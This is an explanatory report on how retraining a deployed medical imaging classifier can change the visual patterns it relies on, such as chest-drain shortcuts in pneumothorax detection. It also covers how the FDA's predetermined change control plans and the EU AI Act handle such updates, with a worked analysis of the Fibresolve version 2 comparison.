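# Detecting changes in learned concepts when a deployed imaging model is retrained or updated

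## What a retrained imaging model can gain or lose

A medical imaging classifier takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for a disease. Hospitals can use the score to move urgent images up the reading list or to point a radiologist to a finding. The maker may later replace the classifier with a retrained version, which can be just as accurate but base its scores on different parts of the image. In the United States, a maker can have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a plan for such updates in advance, which raises the question of whether the plan could require a check on the visual patterns behind the score.

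Manufacturers retrain imaging models because the images change. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes: new scanners, new image-reconstruction software, different patients and changes in how a disease appears. Models become less accurate on such images, and the simple remedy is to add recent cases to the training data and retrain.

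### From pixels to a score

The classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers that receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for a given image are its activations. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divide their disease models into a feature extractor, which turns the image into activations, and a prediction head, which turns the activations into a score. The simplest head computes σ(w·z + b), where z is the extractor's last activations, w and b are the head's weights, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

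During training, a program runs labelled images through the network, compares each score with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This procedure does not specify which pattern in the image the network should use to make its decision.

Full retraining starts over with new weights, so all of them can end up different. Fine-tuning starts from the old version's weights and continues training on new images. The maker may let every layer change, or may freeze the extractor and train only the head. With a frozen extractor, z stays the same for any given image, and only how the head uses it changes. A new architecture replaces the layers, so an activation in the old version has no obvious counterpart in the new one.

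*Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) describes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task can overwrite any weight, including those the old task needed. González and colleagues add that an update can introduce new failures or biases, even when performance at the local hospital improves.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

The maker picks a threshold to turn a score into a yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of diseased images that score above it, and specificity is the share of healthy images that score below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

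The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means diseased images tend to score lower than healthy ones. All of these figures are averages over a test set, so they depend on which images are in it.

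### Kinds of data shift

A data shift is a difference between two sets of images in their patients, scanners, disease frequency or labelling. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a change in patients. The researchers tested software on X-rays of people lying on their backs. These patients were sicker, and many of the images came from mobile machines in intensive care. CheXNet, a public chest X-ray model with a published AUC of up to 0.889 for pneumothorax, did worse on these X-rays.

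*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) compares public datasets in which scanners and disease frequency vary. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, images from one manufacturer's machines carry a letter "R" in the corner, so a change of scanner can introduce a new visible object. Pneumothorax appears in 0.4% of the PadChest training images, compared with 3.1% of the training images and 10.4% of the test images in ChestX-ray14, a large American collection. Labelling methods also differ between datasets. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), ChestX-ray14 takes its labels from written reports, whereas in another collection, SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax, a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax on the image.

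Types of shift are defined using probability, with x for the image and y for the correct label. Kumari and colleagues define covariate drift as a change in p(x), the mix of images, without a change in p(y|x). A new tissue stain causes this in pathology. They define label drift as a change in p(y), the mix of diagnoses, without a change in p(x|y), the look of each diagnosis. Real shifts seldom fit just one definition. Intensive-care images, for example, differ in patients, machines and disease frequency at once.

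Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), the real-world relation between images and correct answers, as when doctors revised which chest X-ray appearances pointed to COVID-19. It is easily confused with concept change, which is a difference between two versions of a model in the visual patterns they encode or use, or in how strongly they do so. Retraining can cause concept change even when there is no concept drift.

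### Encoded concepts and used concepts

A concept here is a visual pattern that a person can recognise and name, such as the pleural line (the thin edge of a collapsed lung), a chest drain, or a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel of the retina). *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov et al., 2024) gives a similar definition, a notion that natural language can describe, as the most common one in the field. It also quotes a narrower definition that includes only features important to the model's decision. The narrower definition combines two separate properties, since a person can recognise and name a pattern that isn't important to the model's decision.

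A model encodes a concept if the concept's presence can be read from its activations, and uses the concept if that presence changes the output. The usual test for encoding is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a frozen model's activations and predicts whether the concept is there. A successful probe does not establish use. If a drain shifts the activations z by a vector d, the probe can detect d, but the formula for the head shows that the score changes only through the product w·d. If that product is zero, the drain has no effect on the score. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, wrote that it is unclear how to establish that a model uses what it encodes. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, gave the same warning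 after reading patients' sex, age and race from the activations of six models.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 X-rays to measure both how well patient attributes can be read from a model's activations and how much linear classifiers rely on them. They trained probes for 24 attributes on frozen activations from six models. They then subtracted from the activations whatever a linear regression could predict from one attribute, retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings on what remained, and measured the drop in AUC. The probes detected sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by 0.018, the largest drop.

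Kim and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. It removes only linear traces, so a non-linear probe could still read sex from the cleaned activations with an AUC of 0.97. The loss in AUC is a statistical association and doesn't prove cause. Sex and heart failure are also facts about a patient rather than visual patterns. Despite these limits, the dissociation is clear. The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the data best predicted the losses, explaining about half of their variation, while ease of reading explained far less. For retraining, this suggests that a concept can be present in the activations without being used until new training images tie it more closely to the diagnosis.

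### The chest-drain shortcut

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors may treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. They insert the drain after the diagnosis, so a drain on an X-ray is evidence that somebody has already found the problem. A classifier that relies on the drain has learned a shortcut, a pattern that appears with the disease in the training images but is not a sign of it.

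Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, documented the shortcut in a public copy of CheXNet. A radiologist reviewed the cases the model had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain. The team labelled drains across the ChestX-ray14 test set and found that the model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax images, so the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier group. The harder group mattered more because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

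Newer models still have this problem. Sourget and colleagues tested six models trained on pairs of X-rays and reports. Five detected pneumothorax better when the patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-recall measure that corrects for disease frequency. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) found higher pneumothorax scores on images with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. This suggests that models use drains as a cue, although images with drains also differ from the rest in other ways.

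Pedersen and colleagues trained probes for pneumothorax on the frozen image network of MedCLIP, one of those six models, and obtained AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This small gap does not rule out heavy use of the drain, because a drain cannot help to separate sick from healthy images when both show one. The team appear to have split the healthy images by drain as well as the sick ones. If both AUCs had been calculated with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be their average weighted by the number of pneumothorax images in each group (1,692 with a drain and 973 without), or about 0.830, but the reported figure is 0.839. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of five images that the team inspected by eye, three were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain.

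In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a DenseNet, a standard image network, on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. The AUC was 0.995 when the test set contained sick patients with drains and healthy patients without them. It was 0.23 when the sick patients had no drains and the healthy patients did, which means the model usually scored the sick patients lower than the healthy ones.

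Kina and Petersen then rescaled the scores separately for images with and without drains, and both AUCs came to 0.73. They conclude that the activations still contain signs of the disease and that the problem lies in the head. The rescaling works on the finished score, so it directly shows only that the score still ranked patients usefully within each drain group. The test set held only 100 images, and the correction requires knowing whether each patient has a drain. In the same experiments, they also trained new heads on two large pretrained extractors, which were kept frozen. The AUCs were about 0.90 in the easy comparison and 0.57 and 0.64 in the hard one. Training a head on unchanged activations was therefore enough to make the model use the drain.

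An update can also weaken the shortcut. Rueckel and colleagues, from a Munich hospital and the manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, compared successive prototypes of a pneumothorax detector. The earlier one had an AUC of 0.767 for patients with chest tubes and 0.601 for those without. The final one reached 0.892 and 0.831, which cut the gap from 0.166 to 0.061. Between prototypes, the team had added images from other clinics and had experts outline the lung edge in every positive training image, up from fewer than half. Because the team made both changes together, the comparison does not show which of them reduced the reliance on tubes.

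### An update that leaves the total unchanged

In Rueckel's case, the overall AUC also rose, from 0.726 to 0.877, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown an improvement. The overall score can also stay the same, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 200 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 160 of them show a drain, the same 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted.

| Pneumothorax images | Number | Old version finds | New version finds |
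|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 160 | 128 (80%) | 152 (95%) |
| Without a drain | 40 | 32 (80%) | 8 (20%) |
| All | 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |

Sensitivity is 80% both before and after the update. Among the 40 patients without a drain, most of them still untreated, the old version misses 8 and the new one misses 32. At least 24 of those 32 misses are negative flips, cases that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Overall sensitivity doesn't change because the new version detects 24 more of the patients with drains, but a doctor already knew about those patients.

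Specificity can hide the change in the same way. Suppose we add 1,000 healthy images, 127 of them with a drain, which is close to the share in Rueckel's data. The old version raises 13 false alarms on the images with a drain and 87 on the rest, while the new version raises 60 on the images with a drain and 40 on the rest. Both versions raise 100 false alarms in total, so specificity stays at 90%.

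Splitting the images by whether they show a drain reveals all of this without examining the model's activations. But the split requires a drain label on every image, and someone must first suspect that the drain matters. In 2019, that suspicion came only after a radiologist reviewed the missed cases by eye.

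## The FDA's guidance on planned changes to AI devices

In the United States, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could require a manufacturer to split its test images by whether they show a drain, which an ordinary accuracy test does not require. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new marketing submission. The plan also lists the tests that each new version must pass, so it is the natural place for a test of concept change.

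### What a plan permits

A manufacturer must normally make a new submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The type of submission depends on the device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. The 510(k) route is for devices that the manufacturer can show are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no such counterpart. A manufacturer can seek a PCCP through any of these routes.

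The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, an approved device that changes in line with its plan needs no supplementary application, provided it remains safe and effective. Section 515C also lets the FDA require that a plan include labelling, notices if the device does not work as intended, and performance requirements for the changes.

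The FDA explains what a plan should contain in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued under the same title in August 2025. FDA guidance is not binding, so "should" marks a suggestion, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law.

An authorised plan, unlike the guidance, binds the maker. If the maker departs from it, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A maker would therefore be free to skip a concept check that the guidance only recommended, but would have to carry out one written into its authorised plan.

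The FDA can also ask for such a check without rewriting the guidance. It says it may request extra protocol components for some types of device. For De Novo devices with a PCCP, it expects to write special controls, which are legal conditions for a whole type of device. These controls may include specific requirements for the plan.

### From the 2019 discussion paper to August 2025

The FDA first described predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in April 2019, in a discussion paper on changes to machine-learning software. According to Healthcare Dive, AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning that their algorithms could not change over time. The plans were a way to allow such changes. After Congress provided the legal basis, the FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance on December 4, 2024.

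In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found few differences between the draft and final text in the types of change the FDA considers suitable or in the required parts of a plan. The most noticeable difference was in the title, which now covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory specialists, noted a new section on version control, under which a maker gives each plan a title and version number and the FDA cites both in its authorisation letter.

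The FDA issued the current version on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The agency's summary of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three parts as the December notice in the Federal Register (2024), in almost the same words. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, mention a decision flowchart and appendices with example scenarios, which the December text also has. These similarities suggest a light revision, although summaries cannot show every change of wording.

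In February 2026 the FDA's website still listed the August 2025 version as final. A separate draft, the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), would set policy for devices in general. The FDA still marked it as a draft in May 2026 but may finalize it soon, since HLC's *AI as health care* lists finishing guidance on predetermined changes, probably this draft, among the 2026 priorities of the FDA's device center.

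### The three parts of a plan

The December 2024 text divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

The description of modifications lists a few specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from additional scanner models, and improving performance in a subgroup of the device's intended patients. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

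The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It must also specify in advance the results that a new version has to reach, called acceptance criteria. The maker then generates the evidence it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA and keeps it in its own records. If the maker later makes a new submission for the device, it summarises the earlier updates, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. The FDA is therefore unlikely to see evidence that the protocol leaves out.

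In the impact assessment, the maker weighs benefits against risks, including harm to patients and unintended bias. For each change, it compares the modified device with the unmodified one, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. It also explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe and effective, so a maker that named reliance on chest drains as a risk would have to say which test guards against it.

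### The four elements of the protocol

**Data management.** Retraining usually needs new images, and the FDA asks how the maker will collect, label, store and use them. The maker describes its rules for including patients, the number and location of the hospitals, and the planned mix of images by sex, age, race, disease, scanner and imaging protocol. It also justifies its reference standard, which is the best available method for establishing each patient's true condition. If clinicians judge the condition, the maker states how many take part, what information they see and how it settles their disagreements.

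The maker must also keep the test images out of model development. The FDA asks separately about test sets that a maker plans to reuse, because developers can gradually learn what is in them and bias the result.

**Retraining.** The maker identifies which processing steps may change and justifies any change of architecture. The FDA's examples of possible changes include a limited set of coefficients, image preparation and the loss function, which measures the error that training reduces. The maker names what will trigger retraining, such as a certain number of new images or observed drift in the data. It also explains how it will limit overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training images that do not carry over to new ones.

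Two of the FDA's questions in this element are closely related to concept change. One is how a maker that retrains only part of the software will make sure the other functions are unaffected. The other is whether retraining could introduce bias, and what the maker would do about it.

For performance evaluation, the FDA asks for the study design, metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The maker compares the new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each update could lose two percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could lose ten.

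The guidance describes a hypothetical device that warns of instability in intensive-care patients. To meet its criteria, a retrained version must raise fewer false alarms than the original, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original's. The sensitivity requirement is called a non-inferiority test. If the margin is m, the new version passes when the whole confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity (new minus old) lies above −m.

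The invented pneumothorax classifier could pass this test. Both versions find 160 of the 200 cases, so the difference in sensitivity is zero. Because both read the same images, the width of the interval depends on D, the number of cases that only one version finds. With equal gains and losses, the 95% interval is roughly 0 ± 1.96√D/200. Given the table in the example, D can be anything from 48 to 80, so the interval is between ±6.8 and ±8.8 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, the new version passes, even though its sensitivity in patients without a drain has dropped from 80% to 20%. With ten times as many cases in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to less than ±3 points, and the new version would pass even with a margin of 5 points.

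The maker could prevent this through its answers to the FDA's questions. It has to say which high-risk subgroups and which challenging cases it will test. If the plan named pneumothorax patients without a drain as a subgroup and set a minimum sensitivity for them, such as 70%, the new version would fail. The maker would then have to record the failure and withhold the update. It could repeat the test only if a root-cause analysis showed that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

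In the update procedures, the maker explains how it will install the new version and what it will tell users about changes in performance, inputs and known problems. It also describes how it will monitor the device after release, including how it will track adverse events for different updates, detect changes in subgroups of patients and, if necessary, return devices to an earlier version.

The FDA also asks whether the maker will rerun stored patient data on the updated model and whether it plans to report clinically meaningful differences. A rerun would identify the patients on whom the two versions disagree, but it would not show which visual pattern caused the disagreement. Determining which version was right would also require a reference standard.

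### A feeding-tube detector

One of the guidance's imaging examples resembles the pneumothorax case. A hypothetical device reads chest X-rays from hospital patients and flags those on which a feeding tube is probably misplaced, so that a radiologist can look at them sooner. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to raise its sensitivity from x% to z%, and to make it compatible with more X-ray machines.

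In the first scenario, the retrained model reaches z%, and its performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to its performance on the old ones. The maker updates the labelling and releases the new version without a new submission. In the second scenario, the maker uses the same image database to train a model that detects pneumothorax with the same sensitivity and specificity as the feeding-tube model. This still requires a new submission because the plan did not include pneumothorax detection.

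Neither acceptance criterion in the first scenario concerns which patterns the model uses. Suppose one hospital X-rays most of its suspected misplacements on a machine that prints a letter in the corner, as some machines in the PadChest collection do. The retrained model could learn to treat the letter as a sign of a misplaced tube. If the test images came from hospitals with the same practice, the letter could help the model reach z%. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from multiple sites that did not supply training data, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The FDA also cautions that a real plan would contain far more detail than its abbreviated examples.

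In one scenario from the intensive-care example, retraining leaves a model's false alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability, and the FDA requires a new submission because the plan did not cover it. The scenario does not address a maker that fails to notice a new ability, or one that notices it but makes no new claim.

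### No evidence about learned features

The FDA's December 2024 guidance does not ask for evidence about explanations, learned features or a model's internal behaviour. It mentions weights, layers and coefficients only as parts that training determines or a manufacturer may change, and does not ask manufacturers to measure what those parts have learned. The FDA also mentions "notice and explanation", one of five principles in a 2022 White House document on AI, and describes the guidance as consistent with all five. However, in its questions for manufacturers, the FDA does not ask them to explain the model's scores.

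This finding applies to the December 2024 text. The FDA's one-paragraph summary of the August 2025 version mentions no new kind of evidence, but the full text may include one.

The FDA does not give a reason for leaving out internal evidence. A maker arguably does not need such evidence if it tests the model's output on every relevant group, because only the output affects patients. But the maker has to choose its subgroups before it trains the new version, so someone must already know which groups are relevant. With CheXNet, the importance of drains was recognised only afterwards.

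### Where a concept check could attach

A concept check could fit under the FDA's existing questions in each of the four elements. The table's middle column paraphrases some of those questions. The right-hand column is an interpretation, and the FDA proposes none of it.

| Element | What the FDA already asks | What a concept check could add |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How will the images vary by patient, scanner and type of care? How will the maker protect the test set? | Labels for named concepts such as drains, and a protected set of probe images on which to compare the versions |
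| Retraining | Which parts of the model will change? Could retraining introduce bias? | A record of which layers change, and a count of how often each concept appears with the disease in the new training images |
| Performance evaluation | Which metrics, subgroups and difficult cases will the maker test? How does the new version compare with earlier ones? | Accuracy with and without each concept, and a measure of how strongly each version uses it, with a limit set in advance |
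| Update procedures | What will users learn about the update? How will the maker monitor it and, if necessary, reverse it? | A note to users about concepts gained or lost, and monitoring of patients who lack a concept the model uses |

Performance evaluation is the most important of these places for a check, because a failed acceptance criterion stops the release. A check under data management or retraining could show the maker that a shortcut was likely, but it would not by itself block the update. A check under update procedures would come after patients had been exposed to the new version.

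Comparing accuracy on images with and without a drain fits the guidance easily, since it is an ordinary subgroup test. A measure based on activations is harder to fit. The FDA wants changes that a maker can verify and validate against criteria set in advance, so the maker would need to know how much the measure varies between harmless retraining runs before choosing a limit. The FDA also wants protocols to be the "least burdensome" for makers to write and for the agency to review, so a maker could fairly object to an activation test that found nothing beyond what a subgroup test already shows. The case for an activation test is strongest for concepts that nobody thought to label.

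### The joint principles and the EU rule

In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five joint guiding principles for PCCPs. Under these principles, plans should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and designed with the device's whole life cycle in mind. A concept check could count as evidence or as transparency, but the principles do not mention one. In June 2024, the same regulators published transparency principles, under which makers should communicate a model's logic when available, among other information. These principles are closer to the subject of learned concepts, but they concern what users know about a device and set no test for an update.

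The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also favours planned changes. A high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and another after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after they reach the market, Article 43(4) explicitly excludes from this definition any changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation.

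The exemption in Article 43(4) is narrower than a PCCP in one respect. The FDA's guidance covers both automatic updates and versions that people retrain, test and release, whereas the Act's recitals describe continued learning as automatic adaptation. A maker that retrains its model by hand would therefore probably have to rely on the general definition in Article 3(23) and show that it foresaw the change in its initial assessment.

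The documentation for a planned change must describe the change, its effect on performance and the technical measures that keep the system compliant. The provider also documents the system's general logic and the relevance of its different parameters. This gives more detail about how the model works than answers to the FDA's questions would, but the Act does not require the provider to compare the patterns that successive versions have learned.

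## Updates to authorised devices: Fibresolve version 2 and a survey of FDA records

Imvaria updated its imaging device Fibresolve under a PCCP and published a comparison of the two versions in July 2026, with its chief executive as a co-author. Fibresolve analyses a chest CT scan, a stack of X-ray slices through the body, to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other interstitial lung diseases can resemble IPF, and some need different treatment. The software returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive".

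### The plan and the new model

Imvaria applied for clearance of the plan on 30 June 2025, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, and the FDA (2025) granted it on 7 November. The plan allows three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the CT scan. For each, Imvaria must use the statistical standards of the original review to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the previous one. The plan lists loss of clinical performance or generalisability as the risk, and accuracy measurements on a test set and routine software tests as the safeguards. The public summary mentions no test of the image features the model uses.

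Sources differ on when the FDA authorised the plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, write that the plan was part of the original De Novo authorisation. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* mentions no plan, and in its 2025 clearance the FDA describes the plan as an addition to the original device. The FDA's records are probably more reliable.

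Version 1 is an ensemble of convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the scan to detect local patterns. Version 2 keeps that ensemble and adds a vision transformer, a network that divides the scan into patches and calculates how much each patch should influence how it processes the others. The transformer also receives the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (FVC), the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Extra layers combine these three values with the image activations before the transformer produces its score.

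Imvaria trained the transformer separately on the same group of patients as version 1, then combined the two models' outputs. Only 63% of the training cases had the clinical inputs. When a patient's age, sex or FVC is missing, version 2 uses only the version 1 model.

### The test on 300 patients

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 with IPF and 217 with other lung diseases. A panel of specialists had settled each diagnosis, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients. The table gives the published percentages and the counts calculated from them.

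| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF patients with a positive result (sensitivity) | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients with a negative result (specificity) | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Correct results | 222 of 300 (74.0%) | 228 of 300 (76.0%) |
| Positive results, right or wrong | 63 | 63 |

Imvaria set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points in advance. Version 2 met it easily, with 95% intervals of −1.2 to +9.1 points for the change in sensitivity and −0.5 to +3.7 points for the change in specificity. But the margin was wide for a device with such low sensitivity. A 10-point drop in sensitivity would mean missing about 8 more of the 83 patients, nearly a quarter of the 34 whom version 1 had found.

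The test also provides little evidence about data shift. The FDA had already reviewed version 1 on these 300 patients, whose scans date from 2005 to 2018. It warned that the results might not hold for modern scanners and required a study of newer images after release. Reusing the old cohort makes the comparison between versions cleaner, since every patient serves as their own control, but it doesn't show whether the results hold for modern scanners. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not an independent external validation.

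### Ten changed results

A net gain of six correct results could mean that only six patients' results changed, or that many more did and new mistakes cancelled some of the improvements. These new mistakes, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, are called negative flips. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of all test cases that are negative flips.

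Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not report the NFR, but it can be calculated from their figures. The versions agreed on 96.7% of the 300 patients, so 10 results changed. Because only two results are possible, each change either corrected a mistake or introduced one. If g patients went from wrong to right and l from right to wrong, then g + l = 10 and g − l = 6, so g = 8 and l = 2. The NFR is 2/300, or 0.7%.

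The same calculation works for two smaller groups in the paper. The first is the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind the FDA authorised the device for. The second is the 124 of them whom doctors could not confirm as having IPF without an invasive test.

| Group | Patients | Changed results | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 300 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Thin-slice scans | 137 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
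| Thin-slice scans, IPF not confirmed | 124 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Both negative flips are therefore in the group for whom the device matters most, because doctors would otherwise consider these patients for a biopsy. Two patients are too few to suggest a pattern, but a manufacturer could easily ask a radiologist what the two scans have in common.

Assuming the confidence intervals were calculated by the usual percentile method, they show that one of the two patients had IPF, which version 1 found and version 2 missed, and the other was a new false alarm. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrap, drawing patients at random from the cohort 3,000 times and measuring the difference between versions in each draw. If version 2 had found every IPF patient that version 1 found, sensitivity could not have fallen in any draw, but its interval extends below zero. The interval for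 specificity also extends below zero, which means version 2 raised a false alarm that version 1 had not.

A published p-value of 1.00 could give the impression that the two versions were equally accurate. It comes from McNemar's exact test, which looks only at cases where two paired answers differ and asks whether the differences lean one way. The answers can be positive and negative results, or right and wrong ones. Of the 10 changed results here, 5 went from negative to positive and 5 from positive to negative, a perfect balance, so p = 1.00. A test of correctness would compare the 8 improvements with the 2 new mistakes:

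p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The published value must therefore come from comparing the numbers of positive results. It means version 2 is no more likely than version 1 to classify a patient as positive. The evidence for better accuracy is still weak, because 0.11 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A further weakness is that the whole net gain in specificity came from the patients whose correct label is least certain. Of the 217 patients without IPF, 54 had disease recorded as "unclassifiable" because the specialists could not decide on a diagnosis. When Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues left those patients out, both versions had a specificity of 90.2%.

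### How much a flip reveals

Some flips happen whenever a developer retrains a model, even if the data and design stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same everyday photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, the NFR was 5.2%.

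To compare models with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide the NFR by (1 − old error rate) × new error rate, the NFR expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. For Fibresolve, that expected rate is 0.74 × 0.24, or about 18%, which would mean 53 negative flips in 300 patients. The actual 2 are about 4% of that. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, two separately trained copies of a network reached 30%. The comparison is loose because their photographs belonged to many classes instead of two, but Fibresolve's low figure is expected because the old model is part of the new one. Also, 29 of the 300 patients had no FVC measurement and so received the version 1 result both times. All 10 changes occurred among the other 271.

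A low NFR does not rule out concept change, either. If every pneumothorax patient in a test set has a chest drain, a model can switch from relying on the lung edge to relying on the drain without any flips. The flips appear only when the test includes patients who show one pattern without the other, as in the earlier invented example.

Trying to prevent flips could preserve a shortcut. Yan and colleagues propose a training method that penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on images the old model classified correctly. In one experiment, it cut the NFR from 6.44% to 2.35% with almost no loss of accuracy. But an old model that relies on drains classifies many patients correctly because of the drain, and the penalty would encourage the new model to copy its outputs on those images.

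### Image features and clinical inputs

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues conclude that the update maintained the device's established behaviour. Their evidence supports this for the device's results on the patients in the study, but they report no analysis of the image features behind those results. They describe the full architecture and training procedure as proprietary.

Even for version 1, the features Fibresolve uses are largely unknown. The FDA lists as a design limitation that the device "does not interpret images according to established clinical radiological features". Doctors looking for IPF on a CT scan check for a pattern of scarring called usual interstitial pneumonia (UIP). Fibresolve does not report whether it found that pattern, and nobody can infer this from the result.

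The FDA's review contains something close to a concept test. A pulmonologist and a radiologist sorted the 137 thin-slice scans by how well they matched the UIP pattern, and the FDA reported version 1's accuracy in each category. Among patients who did not have IPF, the device gave false positives for 11% of those whose scans pointed to another disease, 20% of those with an indeterminate pattern, 38% with probable UIP and 75% with definite UIP. This suggests that version 1 responds to the UIP pattern or to something that accompanies it, though the 75% figure comes from only four patients. The same breakdown for version 2 would have shown whether the association had grown stronger or weaker, but the text and tables of the 2026 paper do not include it.

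When a new version uses extra inputs, Imvaria plans to show the contributions of the model's components alongside each result. The FDA's summary lists "explainability" as a benefit. A doctor could see from this display that a patient's FVC influenced the result, but not which visual patterns did. The plan also sets no limit on how much the contributions may change between versions.

The clinical inputs also make it harder to compare concepts. Suppose, for illustration, that version 2 takes a weighted average of its two parts (Imvaria has not published the actual rule):

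s₂(x, c) = a · s₁(x) + (1 − a) · t(x, c)

Here x is the scan, c is the set of clinical values, s₁ is the version 1 score, t is the transformer's score and a is a weight between 0 and 1. Version 2 still contains everything that version 1 encodes, because s₁ has not changed, but the effect of that information on the combined score can change. For example, if adding a visual pattern to the scan raises s₁ by 0.2 and has no effect on t, then with a = 0.5 it raises the combined score by only 0.1, even though the old model's activations are the same in both versions.

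The effect of a pattern on t may also depend on the patient. Scarring might raise the score a lot when FVC is low and hardly at all when FVC is normal. A fair comparison therefore has to change the image while holding age, sex and FVC fixed, and repeat this for several realistic combinations of those values. The probe images also need to come with those values. A tester who used CT scans without them would trigger the fallback to version 1, compare version 1 with itself and find no concept change.

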